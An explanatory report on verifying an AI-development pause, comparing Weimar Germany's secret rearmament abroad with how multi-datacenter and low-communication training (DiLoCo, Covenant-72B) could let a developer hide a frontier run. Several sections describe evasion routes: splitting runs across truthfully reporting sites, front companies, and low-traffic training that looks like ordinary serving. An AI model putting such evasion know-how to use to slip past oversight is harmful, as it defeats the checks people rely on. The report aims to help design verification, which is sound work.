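The Junkers aircraft factory at Fili was the most ambitious project. The Reichswehr began investing in such projects in March 1922, and Seeckt hoped the factories would one day supply the German army in a war with France. Junkers lost a great deal of money in the poverty and disorder that followed the Russian Civil War. According to War on the Rocks, the factory became one of the most productive aircraft plants in the Soviet Union but still disappointed both sides. Most of the other attempts to move production abroad also failed.

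The flying school at Lipetsk, about 500 kilometres southeast of Moscow, was smaller and more successful. In 1923, after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, the German army ordered 100 aircraft from Fokker in the Netherlands. By the time they were due for delivery, the crisis was over and the army had nowhere to fly them until the Soviet Union offered an airfield.

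Lipetsk had about 140 German staff and trainees in a typical summer and 40 in winter, along with about 340 Soviet employees. At its peak in 1929 it cost 4 million Reichsmarks a year. Almost every German aircraft maker used it. War on the Rocks reports that all seven sent prototypes there, but Johnson later wrote that the Germans signed contracts with six of the seven. The Germans left in the autumn of 1933. *Albatros- und Heinkel-Flugzeuge bei der Fliegerschule der Reichswehr in Lipezk* (Korrell, 2007) gives the date as 12 October.

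The tank school at Kama trained only about a dozen German officers at a time, some for up to two years. Johnson counts more than 200 students, including Soviet ones. German companies sent engineers and prototypes, and the two sides worked on some designs together.

Some accounts date the gas site at Tomka from 1928 to 1931 and others from 1926 to 1933. The 1926 date probably includes Podosinki, on the edge of Moscow, where the joint work began that year. Scientists there practised spraying gas from aircraft, but some tests were too inaccurate for a site so close to the capital, so they moved to Tomka, a much larger site in the Saratov region. The 1933 date fits better with Johnson's statement that most of the bases closed after one more season under Hitler. The research convinced German commanders that gas would not suit the fast-moving warfare they were planning.

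### Submarines in The Hague and guns in Sweden

German companies also used neutral countries. In 1922 several shipyards, including one owned by the arms maker Krupp, founded a submarine design office in The Hague, the Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS). It sold designs to foreign navies, and shipyards in the Netherlands, Finland and Spain built the submarines. German engineers supervised the work, and German sailors helped test the boats. The Finnish submarine Vesikko was the prototype for a class of small German U-boats.

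This kept a group of submarine designers in practice for more than a decade. Britain agreed on 18 June 1935 that Germany could have submarines again, and the German navy commissioned the first one eleven days later. The navy had obviously started building before it had permission, but it could not have built so quickly without designs already tested at sea.

Krupp gave the Swedish arms maker Bofors access to its patents and designs in the early 1920s and acquired roughly a third of the company. Krupp engineers went to Sweden and kept working on guns they could not develop in Germany. Krupp gave up its stake in the mid-1930s, after Sweden tightened its rules on foreign ownership of arms companies.

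A majority-ownership test like the one in the US export rules would have covered IvS, because German shipyards together owned more than half of it, but not Bofors. The Dutch and Swedish governments mostly just allowed foreign companies to do business, whereas the Soviet government was a partner in German rearmament. The control commission could not inspect IvS or Bofors, but the Allies could have pressured both governments and seldom did.

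### What each side gained

The Reichswehr gained trained officers, tested prototypes and experience in using them. It did this cheaply because it built a few prototypes at a time instead of equipping whole divisions. According to Johnson, German designers also borrowed the three-man turret of a Soviet tank, which let crews fire faster and gave commanders better control.

The Soviet Union received capital, machine tools and training, and 156 of its senior officers attended German manoeuvres and courses. The Red Army's head of mechanisation listed the features that Soviet tanks had taken from the work at Kama, including a Krupp suspension, welded hulls and gun sights. When Soviet officers thought the Germans were sharing too little at Lipetsk, they stole blueprints. Soviet factories made 26 tanks in 1928 and 3,121 in 1932, partly with German equipment and advice. In the spring of 1931, the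 German army had ten tanks, all still in testing.

The Soviet Union thus got more weapons from the arrangement than Germany did. A government that knowingly hosts a training run for a developer that is supposed to have paused might also want something in return, such as a copy of the model.

### What the Allies knew and why they did so little

Journalists published the outlines of the secret collaboration as early as the 1920s, as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Origins of World War II* (2022) notes in a review of Johnson's book. The most important leak came from Hugo Junkers, a business partner who had lost money. He owned the company that ran Fili, and he passed details to members of the Reichstag, the German parliament.

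The Manchester Guardian published the story on 3 December 1926 (the preface to Speidel's memoir dates it a day earlier). On 6 December leaders of the Social Democrats, the largest party in parliament, took their own evidence to the chancellor and demanded that the secret rearmament stop. Ten days later Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, described it in a speech to the Reichstag. He knew about Special Group Russia, the cover companies, the Junkers contract and three ships that had brought ammunition from Leningrad. According to the preface, many of his details were right or half right, but apart from the ships he said little specific about weapons work abroad.

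The government lost a vote of no confidence, but the same chancellor soon formed another government, further to the right, and kept the same defence minister. The debate turned into a quarrel between Social Democrats and Communists about whether Soviet shells had killed German workers. A Communist deputy dismissed the claim as a fairy tale, and the Soviet foreign minister's only comment on the affair was "Made in England".

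The disclosures also gave the programme firmer political support. Days before the Guardian article, the defence minister had promised to keep the cabinet fully informed about secret rearmament. In 1927 the chancellor accepted that the cabinet would have to take responsibility for funding it, and in 1928 a government led by a Social Democrat approved a five-year plan costing 350 million Reichsmarks. Work in Russia paused briefly, then expanded.

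The Allies' reaction was even weaker. On 12 December 1926, nine days after the Guardian article, they agreed to withdraw the control commission, which left at the end of January 1927. The commission concluded in its final report, quoted in War on the Rocks, that "Germany has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". The League of Nations could still order investigations in Germany but never did.

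Johnson attributes the inaction mainly to a split between the Allies. By 1927 Britain saw Germany as a possible partner, while France still saw it as a future enemy but would not act alone. The United States had never joined the League, and British and American companies wanted to do business in Germany and the Soviet Union. In the Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson*, Johnson recounts that a new scandal in 1928 revealed that the German navy was illegally building submarines and aircraft, and that the Allies again did nothing.

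The Allies had evidence of the violations from the press, the German parliament and their own inspectors. Better detection would have given them more detail about Lipetsk and Kama, but probably would not have changed their minds. A verifier of an AI pause needs to know in advance who will act on its findings and how.

### How much the sites contributed to later rearmament

Historians disagree about how much the work in Russia mattered. Johnson makes the strongest case for its importance, arguing in War on the Rocks that Hitler could not have launched his wars of conquest without its technical results. Other accounts emphasise how little the Weimar programme achieved before the early 1930s. The preface to Speidel's memoir takes a middle position, describing the arms factories as only a very partial success and aviation as the largest and most successful part of the collaboration.

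Much of the disagreement is about which resources were scarce in 1933. If Germany mainly lacked money and political permission to rearm, the sites were secondary, because Hitler supplied both. By 1938 his government had raised over 12 billion Reichsmarks through a single disguised credit scheme, while Lipetsk cost 4 million in its most expensive year. If Germany mainly lacked instructors and tested designs, the sites were much more important, because an army cannot gain ten years of experience in a few months.

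The careers of the men who went to Russia seem to support Johnson. Brewminate, a history website, reports that 22 future Luftwaffe generals of three-star rank or above had studied, taught or held a command at Lipetsk, and that 17 students from Kama later commanded at least a division in combat. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Reichswehr had few places and presumably gave them to promising officers, many of whom would have risen anyway.

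Germany also had substitutes at home for aviation, since the airline Luft Hansa flew aircraft similar to military ones and civilian flying schools secretly trained military pilots. Tanks had no such civilian cover. The Soviet sites probably saved Germany some years, particularly in training its first tank and air instructors, but it is hard to show that rearmament would have been impossible without them.

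### How far the comparison with an AI pause holds

The clearest similarity is the limited reach of inspection. Germany's promise not to have an air force applied everywhere, but the control commission had no powers outside Germany, so its inspectors could at best have noticed clues to Lipetsk, such as missing pilots. A worldwide pause would have the same weakness if the verifier could enter only the developer's American data centres.

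The host government's attitude also matters. Soviet officials helped hide the sites, so an Allied request to visit Lipetsk would have failed. Most governments that host data centres today are more like the Dutch government, which allowed the work but did not take part in it.

The cover companies correspond to the front companies that rent or buy chips. GEFU would have passed a basic identity check because it was a real company with offices.

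The comparison is most useful for small-scale work. The Germans failed at large-scale production in Russia but succeeded with a few prototypes and a few hundred trainees. A pausing developer could likewise keep a hundred researchers abroad, running experiments far too small to count as frontier training. It might have no new frontier model when the pause ended, but it would have better training methods and a practised team. A pause that limits only the largest training runs would allow this openly, so its drafters have to decide whether to stop research too.

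Unlike an AI company, the Reichswehr belonged to a state, so its officers had diplomats to help them and treason laws to protect their secrets. In 1931 a German court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison over an article about secret military aviation. A company can sue an employee who talks to a verifier, but it cannot imprison anyone, and its own government can search its offices and prosecute its directors. Enforcers lose this advantage if the government wants the training to continue, and a pause agreed between states would then face much the same problem as the Treaty of Versailles.

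The German state was not a single actor, though. War on the Rocks describes the government as largely ignorant of the army's work in Russia before 1926, while the preface to Speidel's memoir says the chancellors and the defence and foreign ministers knew about it. Perhaps a few ministers knew and most of the cabinet did not. Similarly, a developer's chief executive could sign a pause in good faith while a research division continued the paused work, so a verifier should not rely on the signature alone.

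AI training also depends on a more specialised input than arms production did in the 1920s. Many engineering companies could then build an aircraft or a gun, and the Reichswehr had suppliers in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Outside China, Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier training, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them. A verifier with access to their sales records would have a source of evidence that the control commission never had. Those records would be less useful against a developer that already owned enough chips or could get them from China.

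German pilots had to travel to Lipetsk under cover, and their prototypes had to cross the border. A developer that runs a foreign cluster remotely may leave no unexplained travel to notice, which makes evasion easier. But staying home makes evasion riskier for its engineers because they remain within reach of the home country's courts and the verifier's interviewers, whereas the Allies could not question anyone at Lipetsk.

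After the sites closed, Germany still had to build factories, recruit soldiers and produce weapons by the thousand. This took years, and people in London and Paris could see it happening. By contrast, a developer can start using an AI model the day it is finished, so the verifier has to find the training run while it is still going on.

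## One training run across several large data centres

Chips training the same model usually need to exchange data every few seconds, so developers long trained their largest models in one big cluster. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) point out in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that this helped regulators, because a single huge cluster is easy to detect and its chips are easy to count. But fast fibre links now let several data centres train one model together, and a verifier who measures each building separately can miss the run.

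### How the sites stay in step

In ordinary synchronous training, each group of chips holds a replica, a full copy of the model, and all the groups go through the same steps together:

1. Each group runs a different share of the training data through its copy.
2. It works out a correction, which engineers call a gradient: one number for every parameter, indicating which way to change it and how strongly.
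3. The groups exchange their corrections and average them.
4. Every group applies the same average to its copy, so the copies stay identical, and the next step begins.

If one group of chips is late, all the others wait. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a bottleneck anywhere leaves the rest of the chips idle.

Developers also split the model itself, so that each chip holds only some of the parameters. Those chips have to exchange results many times per step, so developers normally keep them close together. The corrections travel between sites only once per step.

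### How much data crosses between two sites

Suppose two sites are training a model with 10^12 parameters, and each number in a correction takes up 16 bits, or 2 bytes. One correction then comes to

10^12 parameters × 2 bytes = 2 × 10^12 bytes, or 2 terabytes.

Each site sends its correction to the other, so averaging them moves about 4 terabytes. If a step takes ten seconds, the link has to carry

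4 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10 seconds = 3.2 × 10^12 bits per second,

or about 3 terabits per second (Tb/s), half of it in each direction.

The amount of data a site sends per step does not depend on how many chips it has, because each site sends one correction for the whole model. A site with 5,000 chips sends as much as a site with 50,000. If more sites join in a ring, the traffic on each link stays roughly the same.

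The 3 Tb/s figure assumes that the sites can send corrections while their chips keep computing. According to Epoch AI's October 2025 study *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, this is partly possible because a site can send the corrections for the model's last layers before it has finished the earlier ones. If the chips had to wait for the whole exchange, and the developer wanted the wait to add only 5% to its computing time, each correction would have half a second to cross. The link would then need about 32 Tb/s in each direction.

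A modern fibre pair can carry that traffic. Epoch AI assumes 64 channels per pair at 0.8 Tb/s each, so the slower version of the exchange would use two of them. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes links between the company's data-centre regions with thousands of times the capacity the example needs. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* puts a typical home upload speed at 60 megabits per second.

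| Link | Capacity | Time to send one 2-terabyte correction |
|---|---|---|
| Home internet connection | 60 megabits per second | 3 days |
| Business internet connection | 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| One modern fibre pair | 51 Tb/s | 0.3 seconds |
| MAREA, a transatlantic cable | 200 Tb/s | 0.08 seconds |
| Meta's links between regions | 16,000 to 48,000 Tb/s | 0.001 seconds or less |

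These times exclude the signal's travel time, which is about 5 milliseconds per 1,000 kilometres of fibre, a tiny part of a ten-second step. Distance therefore matters much less than capacity, and a developer that trains this way needs dedicated fibre or a large share of someone else's.

### What developers have disclosed

Google was already training its Gemini Ultra model across multiple data centres in 2023, according to *Gemini* (2023). It grouped its own chips, called TPUs, into pods of 4,096, split the model among the chips inside each pod, and averaged the pods' corrections to the model. Google did not publish the number of pods, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites outside estimates of 12 to 19.

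Google used the same method for Gemini 2.5, with pods of 8,960 newer chips. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the system spent 93.4% of the run computing. Google attributed the remaining time to recovering from hardware failures, which happened several times an hour, and did not list slow links as a cause. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, by Google engineers (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), repeats the figure. It also gives the computing power of these pods, which converts to a little over 4,000 H100-equivalents each.

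The distance between Google's sites is less clear. Epoch AI suspects that Google trained Gemini 2.5 in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps all on one campus. SemiAnalysis' *Multi-Datacenter Training* describes a group of Google sites in Iowa and Nebraska, three of them about 15 miles apart and a fourth about 50 miles away.

OpenAI also had to train GPT-4.5 on several clusters because the necessary computing power "was not available as part of one cluster", according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*. Clusters can share a campus, so this remark alone doesn't establish that OpenAI trained over long distances.

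Microsoft has gone furthest in building data centres to work together over long distances. It has connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory*. They are on a dedicated network with 120,000 miles of fibre, and Microsoft plans to add more sites. The company says the sites are meant to work on one job, and lists OpenAI and its own superintelligence team among the users. But its announcement does not name a model that both sites trained together.

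Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio spans several buildings, and Meta designed it so that a single training run could use more than one of them. Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus* reported in October 2026 that Meta had finished the first stage and used it to train its Muse Wonder models. This doesn't prove that any single run used more than one building.

Smaller companies can now buy the same capability. In July 2026 the network supplier DriveNets announced that it had connected two data centres 52 miles apart with a 111.2 Tb/s link (DriveNets 2026). The data centres belong to WhiteFiber, which supplies AI infrastructure to other companies. DriveNets, which sells the product, called this the industry's first commercial deployment of its kind. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Cisco and Marvell are also developing equipment for such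 links. If they succeed, a developer will be able to train across two sites without network engineers like Google's or Microsoft's.

### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Epoch AI studied whether the method would still work for a far larger run over much greater distances. Its hypothetical cluster has 23 sites next to gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. Together the sites draw 10 gigawatts, about as much as all the Nvidia AI chips installed by the end of 2024. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre connects them.

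This cluster would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, using 5 × 10^28 FLOP over 100 days. That is 500 times the compute of the frontier-scale run of 10^26 FLOP. Each link would have to carry 6,000 Tb/s in both directions, 30 times the capacity of MAREA. Each step would take about five seconds, and exchanging the corrections would take about 0.22 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during the exchange, the run would last at most five days longer than on a single campus.

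The network would also be cheap compared with the buildings and servers. Epoch AI estimates that it would cost $410 million, of which $290 million is for fibre and $120 million for switches. The buildings would cost about $90 billion, and the servers another $150 billion.

Nobody has built this cluster. In the closest test Epoch AI mentions, Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. The cost estimate also leaves out difficulties such as getting permits in many states and keeping a run going when more links can fail. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses and to spread out only when they can't get enough power in one place.

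A developer evading a pause would have another reason to spread out, since a single huge campus is easy to find. Its network would probably cost more relative to its chips than Epoch AI's, because burying fibre costs about $53,000 per kilometre however little data it carries. A new 4,800-kilometre route would cost about $250 million, or 6% of the price of 100,000 H100s at $40,000 each. Using existing fibre would be cheaper, and Microsoft did this for part of its network. The verifier could look for the permits needed to dig a trench or the contract needed to lease fibre.

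### Twenty truthful sites

Scher and Thiergart describe a run that needs 100,000 H100s, which a developer divides among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Together they could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in about a month. Each site's share would be

10^26 FLOP ÷ 20 = 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Suppose that a pause forbids training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, and that inspectors apply this limit to each building separately. The manager of each site can truthfully report that its 5,000 chips have been training for a month and have done 5% of the permitted amount. On its own, the site would need more than a year and a half to reach the limit. The inspectors will find nothing wrong, even if they count every chip and check every log.

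Unlike in the earlier example of an eleventh site, the list of sites may also be complete. The developer has still broken the pause, but the inspectors are adding up the wrong things.

Small sites also attract less attention. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100, the whole run needs 140 megawatts, but each site needs only 7. The verifier could lower its registration threshold to cover all 20 sites, but it still wouldn't know that they were training the same model.

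Scher and Thiergart suggest, purely as an illustration, that splitting a run this way might cost 30% more. If renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run costs $140 million, splitting it would add $42 million. They were writing about governments that break treaties, but a large AI company could also afford that. The extra cost might be much smaller, as Google has already trained a leading model in blocks of about 4,000 H100-equivalents and lost little time. However, Google did this openly on its own network, and a developer hiding a run might have to accept worse connections.

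### Counting by run, owner or link

The limit in a pause should apply to the whole training run, counting all the computing that goes into one model, wherever the chips are. Each site would have to declare which run it is working on and which other sites are taking part, and the developer would keep one record for the whole run. Developers probably keep such records anyway. Google, for example, directs a run from a single program that can monitor the state of all the chips.

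Inspectors could also catch a site that falsely claims to be training alone. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. In a twenty-site run of this kind, 95% of each averaged correction comes from data at other sites. If inspectors repeated a step using only the local data, their result would not match the site's model after that step. But they would need the site's data and saved copies of its model, which a developer will be reluctant to give.

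Counting by owner requires less access. The verifier adds up all the chips that the developer and its affiliates own or rent, whatever the chips are doing, and finds a total of 100,000 H100s instead of 20 small clusters. One pod of Google's newer Ironwood chips would add about 21,500 H100-equivalents to the total. This method fails if front companies hold some of the sites, so it depends on reliable checks on affiliates and cloud customers.

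When the owners are hidden, it can help to count two sites as one if the connection between them is fast enough for training, much as the US rule on linked data centres adds their capacity together. In the example, the threshold would be about 3 Tb/s. It would have to be much lower for low-communication methods, which exchange corrections less often or compress them.

### Sites that share a network to serve customers

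Companies have good reasons other than training to connect data centres. Meta (2025) recalls that when it began serving users from several regions, people in the same chat could receive messages out of order, because new data reached some regions later than others. It had to build software to keep data consistent across the regions, and that software depends on a network between them.

Counting linked data centres as one site could therefore produce an absurdly large total. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that the Fairwater sites are also connected to older AI supercomputers and to the company's data centres around the world. If every connection counted, Microsoft's entire cloud would be one site that was always over the limit, and the verifier would learn nothing from that.

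The methods give different results for 20 sites training a single model and 20 sites answering customers' questions, even though each group has 100,000 H100s in total.

| What the verifier counts | Sites training one model | Sites serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| Each building | Misses the run | Correctly finds no violation |
| Each run | Finds the violation, if it can get honest records | Correctly finds no violation |
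| Each owner | Finds 100,000 H100s, unless front companies hold some | Finds 100,000 H100s and needs an explanation |
| Linked sites | Finds 100,000 H100s, if the links are above its threshold | May find 100,000 H100s or a whole cloud |

The verifier should therefore choose whom to question by totalling the chips that share an owner or are linked together, but whether the developer has broken the pause should depend on the total for the training run. A cloud company with 100,000 connected chips would have to explain what they were used for, but owning them would not in itself break the pause.

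Network traffic can help check its account. Suppose each of the 5,000 H100s at a site produces 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at 4 bytes each. The answers would total 0.3 gigabits per second. Synchronous training in the example sends about 5,000 times as much in each direction, for a combined total of about 35 petabytes (35,000 terabytes) a day. Copying the finished model to another site to serve customers there requires a single transfer of 2 terabytes.

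Video, backups and database copies also take up a lot of capacity, so heavy traffic does not prove that training is under way. The pattern of traffic may be more informative, since DriveNets describes training traffic as a few extremely large flows that arrive in synchronised bursts, unlike the many small, steady flows in ordinary data centres. A verifier would also need to keep monitoring, because Microsoft designed the Fairwater sites both to train models and to run them for customers, and their use could change after a check.

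Reinforcement learning (RL) is the hardest kind of training to tell apart from serving customers, because it also uses inference. Epoch AI notes that generating the model's attempts at tasks is easier to spread over many sites than pretraining. A remote site can send its attempts back as text and receive an updated model from time to time, so its traffic may look ordinary. If chips are counted by training run, the count has to include those that generate these attempts. To find those chips, the verifier would have to ask each inference site who receives its answers, and check whether the answers go to customers or to a grader.

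## Training that needs little communication between sites

In the trillion-parameter example, two sites that average their corrections after every step need a link of about 3 terabits per second (Tb/s). Few companies have such a link, and a verifier can look for one. Low-communication training removes most of this traffic. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps between exchanging updates, so an ordinary business internet connection may be enough.

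### How rare averaging works

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. Each site holds a replica, and one round of training goes like this:

1. All M replicas start from the same shared model, with parameters θ₀.
2. Each replica trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. Replica m ends up with slightly different parameters, θₘ.
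3. Each replica works out how far it has moved: dₘ = θ₀ − θₘ.
4. The replicas exchange these differences and average them: D = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_M) ÷ M.
5. An "outer optimiser" uses the average to update the shared model: θ₁ = θ₀ − η × D. Every replica copies θ₁, and the next round begins.

The number η sets how far the shared model moves. Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two replicas move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The differences are 0.10 and 0.06, which average 0.08. If η is 1, the new value is 0.92, the average of the two replicas' values.

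Simple averaging gave poor results when Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, tried it. They did better with momentum, which keeps a running total, v, of earlier averages and moves the model further when successive rounds agree on the direction. In the version they chose, step 5 becomes

v₁ = μ × v₀ + D

θ₁ = θ₀ − η × (D + μ × v₁),

where μ, often 0.9, sets how slowly the influence of earlier rounds fades.

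### From 3 terabits to 8 gigabits per second

In the example, a step takes ten seconds and a correction contains 10^12 numbers. If the two sites exchange updates every 100 steps, they do so every 1,000 seconds. If they also round each number to 4 bits instead of 16, an update shrinks from 2 terabytes to 0.5. Together the sites send

2 × 0.5 × 10^12 bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1,000 seconds = 8 × 10^9 bits per second,

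or 8 gigabits per second (Gb/s), half of it in each direction. That is 400 times less than before: 100 times from the rarer exchanges and 4 times from the rounding.

| Method | Steps between exchanges | Bits sent per parameter | Average traffic in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging after every step | 1 | 16 | 1,600 Gb/s |
| Rare averaging | 100 | 16 | 16 Gb/s |
| Rare averaging with 4-bit updates | 100 | 4 | 4 Gb/s |
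| The settings of Covenant-72B, a public run of 2026 | 30 | 0.22 | 0.7 Gb/s |

The original DiLoCo cannot spread this traffic evenly, because its replicas stop at the end of each round, send their whole update at once and wait for the result. On a 10 Gb/s connection, a 0.5-terabyte update takes 400 seconds to send, so the chips in the example would be idle for 400 of every 1,400 seconds, or 29% of the time.

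*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that removes most of the waiting. It divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and sends them in turn while the chips keep training. With 20 fragments, the sites in the example would exchange one every 50 seconds, or every five steps, which is also the longest delay the paper recommends. The link would carry a steady 4 Gb/s in each direction, without the large bursts that usually distinguish training from other traffic.

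This makes it much harder to identify a training run from the links between its sites. A rule that treats two sites as one if their link can carry 3 Tb/s would miss these sites. Lowering the threshold to 4 Gb/s would catch them, but also many ordinary data centres. Heavy traffic is no longer a clear sign of training either. Synchronous training sends about 5,000 times as much data as a site with 5,000 H100s would send when answering customers' questions. The 4-bit version sends only about 13 times as much, and training with Covenant-72B's settings sends little more than twice as much.

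### What the experiments found

The 2023 experiments used tiny models, with at most 400 million parameters. In the main test, eight replicas exchanged updates every 500 steps and reached a perplexity of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same computing and data reached a slightly worse 15.30. Using 64 replicas, and therefore eight times the computing, lowered perplexity only to 14.96.

Just over a year later, Douillard and colleagues tested the streaming version on a model with a billion parameters. In the longest run, the two replicas exchanged 11 terabytes of data, compared with 4,418 in ordinary training, and the resulting model predicted text equally well. The researchers estimated that the run would take about nine hours on a 1 Gb/s link instead of 46 days. But most of their tests used only two replicas, and they said the work most needed next was making training efficient with more replicas.

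The method can also fail if someone copies only part of it. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) rebuilt the part that lets chips train while an update is on its way, but left out the fragments. Its runs, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, broke down after 500 to 900 steps, even though the team had written to the original researchers to check the details because Google had not released its code. A pausing developer with experienced engineers could probably solve such problems, but it would want to practise before relying on the method for an expensive run.

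Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) made the most careful study of how well DiLoCo scales, in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They trained models of nine sizes, with the replicas exchanging updates every 30 steps, and compared the loss with that of ordinary training on the same amount of data. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is again better.

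| Parameters | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.18% | +0.18% | Not reported |
| 10 billion | −0.19% | +0.29% | Not reported |

The penalty grows with the number of replicas and mostly shrinks as the model gets larger. With two replicas, it disappears above about 2 billion parameters.

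These percentages look negligible, but a small improvement in loss takes a lot of computing. In the study's fit for ordinary training, loss falls in proportion to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. Because the researchers increased the data in step with N, computing grows with N². Making up for a loss that is 1.1% higher therefore takes

1.011^(2 ÷ 0.0953) ≈ 1.26

times as much computing. Eight replicas of the 2.4-billion-parameter model wasted about a fifth of their work, and eight replicas of the smallest model wasted more than half. Four replicas of the largest model would have needed only about 6% more computing to catch up.

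The study's fitted curves imply that training with four replicas should match ordinary training at roughly 4 billion parameters and slightly beat it at 10 billion. In the actual tests, four replicas still did a little worse at both sizes. The differences are small, and the researchers tuned these two models less thoroughly than the others, but the results are a reason not to assume that the penalty for many replicas will vanish at a trillion parameters.

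### Sites that can drop out of a run

In all these versions, the replicas still have to keep pace, so one broken site can delay the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Each replica trains at its own speed and sends fragments to a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. The synchroniser waits briefly for late replicas, then averages the fragments it has received, giving more weight to replicas that have processed more data. A replica that was offline picks up the current model when it returns.

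The team simulated a run on 1.2 million chips in which failures occurred less than a minute apart on average. With eight separate replicas, 88% of the available chip time went to useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could shrink and grow as chips failed. In real training runs, models with up to 9 billion parameters scored about as well on standard tests as models trained the ordinary way. These tests are less sensitive than loss, so they could easily miss a penalty of the size that Charles and colleagues measured.

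With this design, inspectors who disconnect a suspected site will not stop the run, because the other sites continue without it. A developer can also mix chips of different generations, since slower replicas do not hold up faster ones. In one test, the researchers mixed two kinds of Google's TPU chips and found no loss of quality, although the slowest replicas ran 18% behind the fastest even before they added further delays. In another, they added replicas temporarily, as if borrowing chips that were idle at night, and finished the same amount of training in as little as 62% of the time. So a developer might assemble a run from older clusters and spare capacity that a verifier had ruled out as unsuitable.

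Google's system logs the order of events so that engineers can replay a training run exactly. Without the log, repeating the run would normally produce a different model, because the result depends on which updates arrive first. A pause could require developers who train this way to keep such a log, so that inspectors could rerun part of the training to check what a site had declared.

### One owner or many volunteers

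The same methods allow two different kinds of project. Kryś and colleagues call training "distributed" if one organisation coordinates it across distant sites, and "decentralised" if a community contributes the computing power and nobody is in overall control. Epoch AI notes that most people associate decentralised training with community projects, although the largest companies are building for training coordinated by one organisation.

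A pausing developer would almost certainly choose distributed training across its own sites over training with volunteers. It already has chips, engineers and money, and it wants to keep the weights to itself. Volunteers would each need a copy of the model to train it, and any of them could leak it or report the run. The developer would also have to defend the model against faulty updates from strangers. Using its own sites avoids these problems and allows faster connections than volunteers have at home.

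Decentralised training raises a separate problem for a pause because there may be no company to bind. Kryś and colleagues warn that regulators might find no obvious person to hold responsible and no way to switch a run off. But they found that no project was fully decentralised in 2025. Even Covenant-72B, which let anyone join, depended on a company that designed the run, software that chose whose updates to use, and cloud storage from Cloudflare. A government that wanted to stop the run could have started with any of these.

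### The public runs up to Covenant-72B

The best evidence that these methods work over the public internet comes from startups and volunteers. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what they called the largest run of its kind in March 2026, a claim that later projects may have overtaken. They compare it with two earlier ones, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience. The usual estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens, which for Covenant-72B comes to

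6 × 72.7 × 10^9 × 1.1 × 10^12 ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

| Run | Parameters | Training compute | Who could take part | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP | Approved participants, up to 14 machines | 82.1% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Approved participants | Not reported |
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP | Anyone, up to 20 contributors at a time | 94.5% |

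Each Covenant contributor needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so a gaming computer was not enough. Contributors trained alone for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, and then exchanged updates for about 70 seconds. Software tested a sample of the updates to check whether each one improved the model and whether its contributor had trained on the assigned data. On average it accepted about 17 updates per round, and at least 70 contributors took part over the whole run.

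The updates were extremely small. For every 4,096 parameters, a contributor sent only the 64 largest changes, using 2 bits for the size of each change and 12 bits for its position. Compared with sending all the changes at 32 bits each, this reduces the data by a factor of

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146.

Google's researchers had found in 2025 that dropping the small changes harmed the model. Covenant's contributors saved what they didn't send and added most of it to the next update, so a small but persistent change would eventually be sent.

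The figure of 94.5% is hard to reconcile with the connection speeds in the paper. At this level of compression, an update for the whole model is about 2 gigabytes, and each contributor had to download up to 19 of them. At the stated limit of 500 megabits per second, that takes about ten minutes, not 70 seconds, and the chips would spend at most two-thirds of their time computing. Perhaps the limit applied to each chip instead of each contributor. Either way, a developer with connections of 10 gigabits per second would hardly be affected, because it could download the same updates in about 30 seconds.

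The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta had released in 2023 and trained on nearly twice as much text. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with Llama 2's 65.6%, but did worse on some tests of common sense. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in the training data make such comparisons unreliable. They did not train a second model of the same size in one data centre, so their results can't show how much the method reduced the model's quality.

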